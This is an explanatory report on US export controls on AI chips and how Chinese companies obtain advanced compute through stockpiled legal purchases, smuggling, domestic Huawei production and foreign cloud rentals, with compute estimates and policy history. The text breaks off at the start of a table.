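# China's access to advanced AI chips through stockpiles and foreign cloud providers

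## AI chips and the US export rules

Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and for most of that time exporters could expect a refusal. Chinese companies have trained and run large AI models throughout. They use chips bought before a restriction took effect, smuggled chips, chips made in China with many foreign parts, and chips in other countries' data centres that they access over the internet. The US government has rewritten its rules several times to close some of these channels. The rules are hard to understand without some knowledge of the hardware, because each one depends on a particular part of the chip or a particular measure of it.

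### What goes into an AI chip

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor that does a huge number of multiplications and additions at once. Training or running a model is almost entirely this kind of arithmetic, and an ordinary processor does it far too slowly. AI chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from a research group that tracks computing power, gives the H100's launch price as $34,000. Leading AI projects need tens to hundreds of thousands of chips like it.

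An AI chip does its computing on the die, a piece of silicon that measures about eight square centimetres in a large chip. The die can only process data that has reached it, so the maker mounts stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside it. An H100 has one die and five stacks, according to the think tank IFP. Bandwidth is the amount of data the memory can pass to the die each second. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that too little bandwidth leaves a very expensive processor idle much of the time. It also cites an estimate that HBM accounts for roughly half the cost of manufacturing an Nvidia AI chip. Building a competitive AI chip therefore requires a supply of both dies and HBM.

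Very few companies make the processor dies or the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs its chips but has them made by TSMC in Taiwan, which also makes AI chips for Google, Amazon and AMD. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the world's HBM. They ship it to TSMC, which packages it with the processor dies. TSMC depends on ASML of the Netherlands, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest features on silicon.

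China's supply chain is shorter and weaker. Huawei designs the Ascend series, the country's leading AI chips. CSIS judges SMIC to be practically the only Chinese manufacturer able to make dies for them, and SMIC has to do so without EUV machines. The most likely domestic supplier of HBM is CXMT, China's main producer of DRAM, the type of memory chip stacked to make HBM. Huawei long worked around these weaknesses by buying abroad. It relied on TSMC for dies and on imports for HBM until the US tightened the relevant controls, according to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025).

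AI chips are hard to produce partly because their dies are large. *All In* (Goujon and Kleinhans, 2023) compares a phone processor with a die of 98 square millimetres to Nvidia's A100 AI chip, which has a die of 826 square millimetres. TSMC made both with the same generation of technology. About 600 of the phone dies fit on a standard silicon wafer, but only 66 of the A100's. If each wafer has 20 random defects and each defect ruins one die, the phone chip maker still gets 580 good dies (97%), while the AI chip maker gets 46 (70%). SMIC can approach TSMC's older technology only by passing the wafer through its lithography machines several times for a single layer, which is slower and adds errors. A factory that mass-produces phone chips may therefore still struggle to make AI chips at an acceptable cost.

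### Training and inference

Training, the computation that creates or improves a model, is split over thousands of chips that must keep exchanging intermediate results. If the links between them are slow, the chips sit idle waiting for data. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* treats this as one of the main limits on training hardware. H100s come in groups of eight, and within a group each chip can send 450 gigabytes a second to the others, about a seventh of the speed at which it reads its own memory. Traffic between groups is slower still. A developer training a large model therefore wants many good chips in one place, connected by costly networking.

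Inference, the computation that runs a finished model for its users, places different demands on the hardware. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the active parts of the model from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* lists the chip's memory bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes a second, so a single H100 needs about 21 milliseconds to read the model. The arithmetic for that token, at roughly two operations per parameter, would take the die about 0.07 milliseconds at full speed, so with one user the die is idle more than 99% of the time.

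Providers reduce the waste by serving many users at once, so that one pass through the memory yields a token for each of them. Still, Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* describes the arithmetic units as waiting on memory for most of the token-writing phase until enough requests fill them. Chips that answer different users also exchange little data, so a company can spread inference over many sites and several kinds of chip. It mostly needs memory bandwidth and a large number of chips. A restriction may therefore hurt training badly and inference less, or the other way round.

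### Two ways of counting computing power

Researchers usually add up different chips in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates these by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an H100. (The bit length is the precision of the numbers, and modern AI work can use fairly low precision.) Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 H100-equivalents. You et al. estimate that Huawei's Ascend 910C can perform 1,500 to 1,600 trillion operations per second, or a little under 0.8 H100-equivalents, but they had to assume an 8-bit figure because Huawei has not published one.

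US law uses a related measure, total processing performance (TPP). The unit of work is the multiply-accumulate step, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and each step counts as two operations:

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions × bit length

Manufacturers' data sheets normally count both operations already, so the H100's total processing performance is its listed speed multiplied by the bit length. SemiAnalysis gives 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits the speed is 989 trillion, and 989 × 16 = 15,824. The results are nearly the same because halving the precision roughly doubles the speed. Multiplying by the bit length therefore stops a seller from changing a chip's legal status by quoting a different number format.

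Both measures rate a chip by its theoretical peak performance, so they leave out memory, networking, software and utilisation, the share of the time that a chip does useful work. Nvidia built the H200 around the same die as the H100, but with six stacks of better HBM instead of five. It counts as one H100-equivalent and has the same TPP, yet it is clearly better for inference. Networking matters because a thousand chips with poor links will train a model more slowly than a thousand with good ones. *InferenceMAX* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) treats software as one of two pillars of inference performance, with almost daily gains on the same hardware. Epoch AI counts chips on delivery, when they may not have been switched on yet.

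In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index of inference capacity that includes memory and the links between chips. According to a listing in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year by that index, while 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents are good enough to tell a national stock of one million from one of five million, but they are a poor guide to which of two similar stocks could serve more users.

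### The controls of 2022, 2023 and 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export controls, issued the first broad restriction on 7 October 2022. Earlier measures had targeted particular companies; in 2020, for instance, the first Trump administration stopped TSMC from making chips that Huawei had designed. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) applied to all of China. It created a legal category for advanced AI chips and required a licence to send them there, with a "presumption of denial" for most applications. It also restricted chipmaking equipment, so that China could not buy the machines to make the chips itself. BIS gave military modernisation, weapons design and surveillance as its reasons.

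The rule took effect almost at once, and companies complained. BIS replied a year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking tools and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

The 2022 test had a gap of its own, however. It caught a chip only if both its arithmetic and its links to other chips were fast. Within months Nvidia was selling China the A800 and H800, which had slower links and were otherwise close copies of the A100 and H100. The revision of 17 October 2023 dropped the link speed from the test and put two conditions in its place. A chip now needed a licence if its TPP was 4,800 or more, or if its TPP was 1,600 or more and its performance density (TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres) was at least 5.92. BIS added the density condition so that nobody could get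 the same computing power by combining a larger number of small chips. Just below these lines lay a band of data centre chips that a seller could export to China after notifying BIS. Goujon and Kleinhans worked out where some existing chips fell:

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Sale to China from late 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 19.45 | Licence, normally refused |
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 6.04 | Licence, normally refused |
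| Nvidia A800 | 4,992 | 6.04 | Licence, normally refused |
| Google TPUv4 | 4,400 | 7.81 | Licence, normally refused |
| Nvidia L40 | 2,896 | 4.76 | Notification |
| Nvidia V100 | 2,000 | 2.45 | Not in either category |

The A800 has the same figures as the A100, which is why it could not survive a test that ignored link speed.

The other gap in the 2022 rule was that it let Chinese companies buy controlled chips for data centres outside China. The 2023 revision required a licence for sales to any company that has its headquarters in China, or whose ultimate parent does, wherever the company operates. It also extended licensing to 44 countries to catch chips being sent to China through third parties. BIS would normally approve sales to destinations not under a US arms embargo, unless the buyer had a parent in an embargoed country.

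Neither rule had placed a country-wide restriction on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Chinese firms were buying it in what CSIS calls "massive volumes", Huawei mostly from Samsung. With imported HBM and a die from SMIC or from stock, Huawei could build the kind of product that the US would not let Nvidia sell. On 2 December 2024 BIS announced *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which cut off China, and Chinese-headquartered companies everywhere, from the more advanced HBM. The threshold is a bandwidth of 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of the memory stack. In practice, HBM2, which dates from 2016, remained available under strict conditions on who used it and for what, while all newer types were cut off. The rule applies to SK Hynix and Samsung because both manufacture with American equipment, which gives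 the US a legal claim over the product. BIS also restricted more of the tools for making HBM and for the repeated lithography passes on which SMIC depends.

In April 2025 the US extended the licence requirement to the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The US partly eased this restriction later that year, and a January 2026 policy made licensed sales of the more powerful H200 possible.

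### Why renting fell outside the rules

All three rounds dealt with goods that cross a border or change hands, but a company that rents computing power receives no goods. In October 2008, a firm asked BIS how export law applied to cloud computing, and BIS (2009) answered the following January in an advisory opinion. Export Law Blog's *BIS Considers Imposing Export Controls on Remote Access* quotes the central reasoning: giving access "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology". BIS considered providing computing capacity a service, which the regulations did not cover because they applied to items. BIS (2014) revisited the question for programs that customers use in the cloud without downloading them. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that cloud companies built their compliance systems on this reading for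 nearly twenty years.

BIS did have one way to restrict services. It can bar "US persons", which includes American citizens and companies, from supporting certain activities abroad. *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that this power would be a weak way to restrict cloud rentals. It applies only if the provider knows what it is supporting, and no rule required cloud companies to find out where their customers were. A foreign provider could also avoid the restriction just by taking Americans off its China sales team.

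After the 2023 revision, a Chinese cloud company could no longer buy H100s for a data centre in, say, Singapore, but it could still rent them there from a Singaporean or American company. BIS acknowledged the concern and asked for comments. CSET (2024) advised against restricting rentals, arguing that few Chinese developers seemed to be renting abroad, that foreign providers would take over any business American ones gave up, and that the US government would lose information about what Chinese developers were doing. It cautioned, however, that demand for foreign data centres would probably grow as the chips available inside China fell further behind.

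BIS could also have attached conditions on renting to its chip export licences, but historically it had not, according to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026). The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted remote access slightly, but the second Trump administration suspended it before it took effect. When Tan wrote in May 2026, Chinese companies could lawfully rent the best Nvidia chips, even in data centres inside the United States. BIS had few powers there because a domestic sale of chips is not an export. The remote access rule of 19 November 2026 was the first rule in force to restrict such rentals.

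A Chinese company can gain access to advanced AI chips in four ways. It can buy foreign chips legally, either before export rules cover them or under a licence, and use them for years. It can buy smuggled chips. It can buy domestic chips, mainly from Huawei, whose production has drawn on stocks of foreign dies and memory. Or it can rent chips in a data centre abroad.

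## How much AI computing power China has and where it comes from

Neither the US nor the Chinese government publishes a count of all the AI chips that Chinese companies have bought, smuggled, made or rented. The most detailed public estimate is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in spring 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria's central estimate is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with 90% confidence that the true number is between 1.8 and 4.8 million.

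| Route | Zakaria's central estimate, spring 2026 (H100-equivalents) | Share of total | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 463,000 | 16% | 395,000–570,000 | Sellers' financial reports |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 16% | 194,000–1,345,000 | Simulation from known cases |
| Chips from Chinese makers | 904,000 | 32% | 560,000–1,100,000 | Company reports, outside estimates |
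| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% | 600,000–1,800,000 | Simulation from known projects |
| Total | 2,845,000 | 100% | 1.8–4.8 million | |

The components add up to 2.85 million, which Zakaria rounds to 2.8 million. A companion article in ChinaTalk gives the chip count as 2.7 million, and its separate estimate, based on workloads, is 2.8 million. These differences are far smaller than the uncertainty.

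The ends of the range for the total are almost exactly the sums of the four routes' low ends (1.75 million) and high ends (4.8 million). That would be right only if Zakaria had erred in the same direction on every route. If the errors are unrelated, some will cancel out, and the range should be narrower. The central estimate of 2.85 million is also probably slightly too low given Zakaria's own inputs. The ranges for smuggling and remote access extend much further up than down, which makes the median of the sum higher than the sum of the medians.

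### The four routes in the count

Zakaria has the most confidence in the figure for legal purchases. Nvidia and AMD are listed companies that report their sales, and Epoch AI had already converted those reports into chip counts. Most of the chips were Nvidia H20s. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of them before the US restricted the chip in April 2025, but an H20 does only about 15% as much arithmetic as an H100, so together they equal 224,000 H100s. The 116,000 H800s each count as one H100. Some 198,000 A100s and 121,000 A800s, each worth a little under a third of an H100, add another 100,000 H100-equivalents, and AMD's chips add 22,000. The A100 count is the least certain, because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide until October 2022 and the number that went to China has to be estimated, whereas Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 for Chinese customers.

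Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the Chinese-made computing power, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs. Zakaria also counts nine smaller makers, the largest being Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, with some 470,000 chips. The nine have sold 1.2 million chips, nearly as many as Huawei, but these provide less than a third as much computing power because their average chip has about 17% of the computing power of an H100.

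Zakaria says that the Chinese numbers come directly from company reports. This is truer of the smaller makers, several of which are publicly listed or plan to be, than of Huawei, which is unlisted. The Huawei counts come from Epoch AI, which relies partly on outside analysts and press reports. Converting these counts into H100-equivalents also depends on an assumed 8-bit speed. Zakaria adds that nobody outside has properly tested whether the chips and their software perform as Huawei promises, so both ends of the range of 560,000 to 1.1 million may be too high.

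For smuggled chips, Zakaria took the 2024 figure of 140,000 from CNAS (2025), a report by a Washington think tank, and ran a simulation to estimate the 2025 figure. Across 200,000 runs, each drawing the unknown inputs at random from plausible ranges, the median was 312,000 H100-equivalents. Shortly before publication, news broke of an alleged plot by people at the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. Including that case raised the median by 30%, from 240,000, and Zakaria warns that the next prosecution could do the same. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), published a few weeks later, put the total through 2025 at 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

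Remote access is the largest component, and the one Zakaria is least sure about. Zakaria first counted data centres that Chinese companies have helped to build abroad. The most important is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving the American cloud company Oracle and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Tencent and Alibaba have projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Zakaria then added ranges for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, drawn from tender documents and press reports, and multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered deals. All four major American cloud providers declined to tell Zakaria how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers.

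Without that information, other estimates can come out very differently. A post from May 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The estimate starts from the roughly 16 million that American cloud providers hold and subtracts what American AI labs rent to find how much could be left for Chinese customers. The top of that range is a ceiling on what is physically possible rather than a serious estimate of use. Still, Zakaria's range for remote access, 600,000 to 1.8 million, looks too narrow. It spans a factor of three, while the range for smuggling spans a factor of seven, even though Zakaria considers remote access the more uncertain of the two.

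Legal purchases and Chinese-made chips together come to 1.37 million H100-equivalents, or 48% of the total. This share is based on sales records, though the records for Huawei are indirect. The other 52% is inferred from partial evidence. Zakaria argues for a reporting requirement for cloud companies because it could change the estimate a lot, whereas better data on Nvidia's sales would hardly improve it.

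The four kinds of capacity also differ in usefulness. Nvidia does not service smuggled chips, which may make them hard to run in large clusters. Zakaria also doubts that Chinese companies can train large models on rented chips, because sending data over long distances causes delays. That argument seems weak, because the heavy data traffic in training runs between chips in the same data centre, and the distance to the engineers in Beijing hardly matters. A reader who made the same objection in the article's comments suggested that China's limits on sending user data abroad were a more likely barrier.

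### Chips owned, chips in China and chips available

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025. Zakaria used Epoch AI's world total of 20 million H100-equivalents but concluded that China had access to more than an eighth. The two estimates differ mainly in which chips they count, since Zakaria took the numbers for Nvidia, AMD and Huawei from Epoch AI.

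Epoch AI's figures count chips by owner. *AI Chip Owners*, the page that explains the data, attributes rented chips to the cloud company and not to its customer, so a chip that ByteDance rents from Oracle counts as American. The April announcement also left out smuggled chips. The underlying sales data from You and colleagues cover only five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), so T-Head and the other small Chinese makers are missing.

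Zakaria's components make it possible to move from one definition to the other in steps:

| Chips included | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Legally bought Nvidia and AMD chips, plus Huawei's | 1.16 million | 5.8% |
| Adding the smaller Chinese makers | 1.37 million | 6.8% |
| Adding smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9.0% |
| Adding remote access | 2.85 million | 14.1% |

(From the second row down, the world total is 20.2 million, because the smaller makers' chips have to go into it as well.)

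The Chinese share is 5.8% counting only leading chips that Chinese companies lawfully own, and 14.1% counting chips they can use. Remote access explains about three fifths of the gap, smuggling just over a quarter, and the smaller makers the rest. The 5.8% is a little above Epoch AI's "just over 5%", partly because of a mistake that Epoch AI has since corrected. According to its changelog (Epoch AI, 2026), the world total in the ownership data was about 1 million too high until 15 April. Dividing by the uncorrected total of 21 million instead of 20 million gives 5.5%.

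The same changelog records a more important revision on 30 April 2026, when Epoch AI added smuggled Nvidia chips to the ownership data. Including its central estimate of 660,000 would raise the Chinese share from 5% to about 9%. The 5% figure was accurate for a count that excluded smuggled chips, but people who quote it as China's share of the world's AI chips are using a definition that Epoch AI dropped within a month.

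One can also count the chips that are physically in China, whoever owns them. Epoch AI did this in October 2026 with customs records, which are useful because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so the chips cross at least one border on the way to a data centre. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, about 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The third row of the table, which leaves out only the chips abroad, comes to 9.0%, or 10.0% with Epoch AI's higher estimate of smuggling. The customs data run further into 2026, so the match is partly luck, but it is mildly reassuring that trade records and a tally of sales and court cases give similar results.

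The reader who commented on Zakaria's article cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.) If these are 16-bit operations, the figure equals 1.6 million H100-equivalents, not far below Zakaria's estimate of 1.82 million for chips inside the country. If they are 8-bit operations, it equals only 0.8 million, and Zakaria's estimate would look much too high. The reader did not give the bit length, so it is unclear which comparison applies.

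### Whether half of it comes from smuggling and renting

In November 2026, Erich Grunewald, who had earlier co-written the CNAS estimate of smuggling, wrote in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Chinese companies probably get almost half of their AI computing power from chips that are smuggled or used remotely. The share is 52% using Zakaria's figures, or 55% with Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling in place of Zakaria's.

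These estimates agree more closely than their uncertainty would suggest, so the difference between "almost half" and "just over half" is not meaningful. If legal purchases and Chinese production stay at Zakaria's central estimates, the share is 37% with smuggling and remote access both at the bottom of their ranges, and 70% with both at the top. The estimates are also for different dates. By November, Huawei had had most of another year to make chips, which would lower the share, but smugglers and cloud companies had had the same time to raise it. Licensed sales have added little so far. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the US government allowed them in December 2025, which would add 1.4% to Zakaria's total.

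*Recursive Self-Denial*, a forecast published on 2 December 2026 by the China research firm Rhodium Group, supports a similar conclusion. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese companies. It puts the American lead in 2027 at six to one, or twelve to one if the US stopped remote access and smuggling and withdrew the H200 licences. Assuming the American figure is the same in both cases, the lead can double only if the Chinese figure halves. The forecast therefore implies that these three sources will supply about half of Chinese companies' computing power in 2027. It depends on guesses about Chinese production, but it suggests that this share is unlikely to shrink soon on its own.

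The combined share is also more reliable than either part, because it can be unclear whether chips were smuggled or rented. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips, and Epoch AI included these in its list of alleged smuggling. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. If the missing chips were in Southeast Asia serving Chinese customers all along, they should be counted as remote access rather than smuggling, which would change both parts but not their sum.

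### Cut-off dates

The world's stock of AI chips is growing so fast that an estimate of any country's share depends noticeably on which month's world total is used. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported Epoch AI's world total in January, and by spring the total was 20 million. The same figure for China, Zakaria's 2.85 million, is 19% of the January total but 14% of the spring one. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, a country that acquired no chips for six months would lose about 45% of its share.

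China has been acquiring chips more slowly than the United States. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's customs data, reports that the American share of newly acquired computing power was 78% in the first half of 2026, compared with 72% for the whole period since 2022. China can therefore own more chips every year and still fall behind in relative terms.

Zakaria's count also mixes dates. The figures for several small makers stop in mid-2025, those for smuggling stop at the end of 2025, and the work on remote access used reports into 2026. All of it is now more than six months old, and the newest evidence suggests that at least the smuggling figure is now too low. In December 2026, SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reported that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power draw of more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China.

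Gigawatts convert only roughly into H100-equivalents. The Decoder gives more than 10 gigawatts for the world's 15 million H100-equivalents, and at that ratio SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts would be about 2.2 million. But a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as the chips inside it, so if SemiAnalysis means whole data centres, the figure is closer to 1.1 million, still more than double Zakaria's 452,000. If 1.1 million is right and the rest of the count is unchanged, replacing Zakaria's figure with it brings China's total to about 3.5 million H100-equivalents by late 2026.

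### Old and weak chips

In Epoch AI's customs data, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but about 10% of the computing power, so the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. The obvious reasons are the H20 and the chips from small Chinese makers. Counting chips would therefore overstate China's computing power, and H100-equivalents correct for this by adjusting for chip performance.

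H100-equivalents may, however, understate the H20's value to companies that mainly want to run finished models. Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed but gave it a lot of memory bandwidth, and Zakaria considers it arguably better than an H100 for inference. If each H20 counted as one H100 for inference, legal purchases would rise from 463,000 to 1.73 million, making them the largest of the four routes, and the total would rise to 4.1 million. This doesn't give a new Chinese share of the world total, because other chips would also need adjusting for memory. But the ranking of the routes depends on how the chips are used. The old legal purchases, though a small part of the total in H100-equivalents, may be doing a good deal of the daily work of answering users.

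Estimates also depend on assumptions about which chips people smuggle. Zakaria treated the 140,000 chips that CNAS estimated for 2024 as 140,000 H100-equivalents. But about a third of the chips in the CNAS model were A100s, and Epoch AI's conversion of the same model gives only 103,000 H100-equivalents. For 2025, Zakaria's figure may instead be too low, because Epoch AI assumed that about half the smuggled chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. A B200, one of the Blackwell chips, does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H100. This mix explains about half of the gap between Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents and Zakaria's of 452,000. The other half comes from the number of chips, which is 466,000 in Epoch AI's estimate and 378,000 in Zakaria's model.

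Zakaria's total is closer to a count of chips acquired than of chips still working. It doesn't subtract chips that have burned out, and the oldest A100s it includes date from 2020.

### Comparison with Google

Google alone held about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI. That is 1.8 times Zakaria's central estimate of all the computing power available to Chinese companies, and more than four times what they lawfully owned under Epoch AI's original definition. Google's self-designed chips, its TPUs, account for almost 4 million, which alone exceeds Zakaria's central estimate for China. China would come close to Google only at the top of Zakaria's range, 4.8 million.

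Google divides its AI chips among its AI lab (Google DeepMind), its search and advertising products, and outside customers who rent them. China's total is spread more thinly, across ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and many smaller companies and public bodies, so the comparison probably understates how much more computing power a leading American lab could put into a single project than a Chinese lab could.

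Such a comparison can also count the same chips on both sides. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese customers were using some of these companies' chips, so China depends on American companies for part of its computing power. Those chips count towards both the companies' holdings and Zakaria's total for China.

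## Nvidia chips bought legally and stockpiled

Chinese companies bought most of their legal Nvidia chips between one US rule and the next. Since 2022, whenever news has gotten out that BIS is preparing a new limit, they have ordered as many chips as they can before it takes effect. Nvidia then designs a chip that falls just below the new limit, and Chinese companies buy that one too, until the US government restricts it after a year or so. Because the controls apply to sales and not to use, the companies can lawfully run the chips they bought for as long as the hardware lasts.

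### From the A800 to the H20

The H800 was on sale for only about seven months. Nvidia announced it in March 2023, and on 23 October, six days after BIS revised its test, the US government told the company to stop exporting it, according to an April 2025 analysis by the Institute for Progress (IFP). Chinese customers acquired 116,000 H800s in that time, by ChinaTalk's count, and bought 121,000 A800s over a somewhat longer period.

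DeepSeek, an AI lab in Hangzhou, trained its V3 model in under two months on 2,048 H800s, less than 2% of the total. It released V3 in December 2024, 14 months after the last legal sale of the chip. Chinese chipmakers have stockpiled in the same way. Plans for the December 2024 export controls on memory leaked almost six months early, which IFP says gave Huawei time to buy about a year's supply of memory.

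Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. That is less than half the 2023 licence threshold, and just under the 2,400 threshold for notification that applied to chips with the H20's performance density. The thresholds did not take memory bandwidth into account, and IFP rates the H20 as about 20% faster than an H100 for inference, though much slower for training. Nvidia made at least a million H20s in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that about a million Nvidia chips legally reached China that year, five times the number of Ascend 910Bs that Huawei reportedly made.

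### The H20 in 2025

In early 2025, as Chinese firms rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s. At roughly $12,000 each, that is about 1.3 million chips, more than all the H20s already in China.

IFP argued that delivering them would probably be illegal even though the H20 was below the limits. US law also bars the export of much weaker chips if the buyer will put them in a "supercomputer" in China. It defines a supercomputer as a system that can do 200 petaflops at 32 bits within 41,600 cubic feet. About 2,700 H20s reach that speed, and IFP calculated that they would take up about 15,000 cubic feet in a normal layout. To stay within the law, the three companies would have had to split their order among nearly 500 separate clusters, which few companies that train large models would choose to do.

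Shortly after IFP published its analysis, Nvidia disclosed that the US government had restricted the H20. By then Chinese customers had about 1.5 million H20s. If roughly a million had arrived by the end of 2024, then another half a million arrived in the first months of 2025, and most of the $16 billion order went undelivered.

The US government changed course within three months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump, and in July Nvidia announced that it would receive licences to resume sales. The administration then said it wanted 15% of the proceeds. At the end of August, Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had sold no H20s to China in the previous quarter and that the government had not yet published a regulation on the 15%. Nvidia thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the next quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved.

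Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s. At $12,000 a chip, that is about 4,000 chips, compared with the 170,000 to 420,000 it had hoped to sell. Chinese officials had raised security concerns about the H20 and were discouraging companies from buying it. Nvidia blamed geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition, according to VectorShift's summary of its November 2025 earnings call. Competition can hardly explain much of the shortfall, because three companies had ordered $16 billion worth of the same chip only months earlier and Huawei had not caught up since then. The unsettled terms on the US side may have put off some buyers, but Beijing's pressure is more likely the main cause.

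### The H200 and the rule of January 2026

In December 2025, Trump said the US would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers. TrendForce (2025), a Taiwanese market research firm, expected Chinese cloud companies to buy aggressively if sales went well, because the H200 outperformed both the H20 and every Chinese chip. It also warned that the Chinese authorities might impose their own restrictions.

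The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well inside both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, the other chip the rule names, barely qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900. The bureau seems to have chosen these limits to fit existing chips, whereas Nvidia had designed the A800, H800 and H20 to fit earlier limits.

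The limits exclude Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. The B200 exceeds both, with a TPP of 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* discusses the B30A, a reduced Blackwell chip with half the performance of Nvidia's flagship B300. The B30A would have more than 12 times the processing power of an H20, giving it a TPP above 28,000, so it would also be excluded.

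A chip that meets the limits still needs a licence. For each product, the seller may send China and Macau no more than half the computing power it has shipped to US customers since the product's launch. It must also certify that the exports will not delay any American order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. BIS evidently read this condition less strictly than Senator Elizabeth Warren, who said BIS could not approve a single H200 licence if it applied the rule in good faith, because American demand far exceeded supply (quoted in Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues, 2026, *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China*).

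Before export, a laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips match their description. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the US and no financial interest in the sale. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips must pass through the US on their way to China, and the US government collects a 25% tariff when they enter the US.

The remaining conditions concern the customer. The seller must confirm that the chips are not for military use, describe how the buyer screens users, and list any intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A buyer that rents out the chips needs BIS's approval to pass model weights trained on them to anyone not named in the licence application. These checks rely on the buyer's answers, although BIS reserves the right to verify them.

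The easier review applies only to chips going to China and Macau. If a Chinese company wants H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia, BIS still reviews the licence application with a presumption of denial.

### Why so few H200s arrived

Grunewald forecast that China would acquire computing power equal to about 320,000 of Nvidia's B300s in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. Legally imported H200s would supply about 60% of it. A B300 is worth about 2.5 H100s, so the central forecast implies roughly 490,000 H200s. Grunewald's November estimate was that about 40,000 had reached the mainland, a twelfth of that number. If the rest of the forecast was right, H200s supplied about 11% of China's new computing power.

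The gap is slightly smaller if we count chips sold instead of chips on the mainland. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the H200's generation, in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. At an assumed price of $34,000 each, that would be about 70,000 chips, a seventh of what the forecast implies.

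Each government at times allowed far more H200s than actually arrived:

| 2026 | Permission or estimate | H200s |
|---|---|---|
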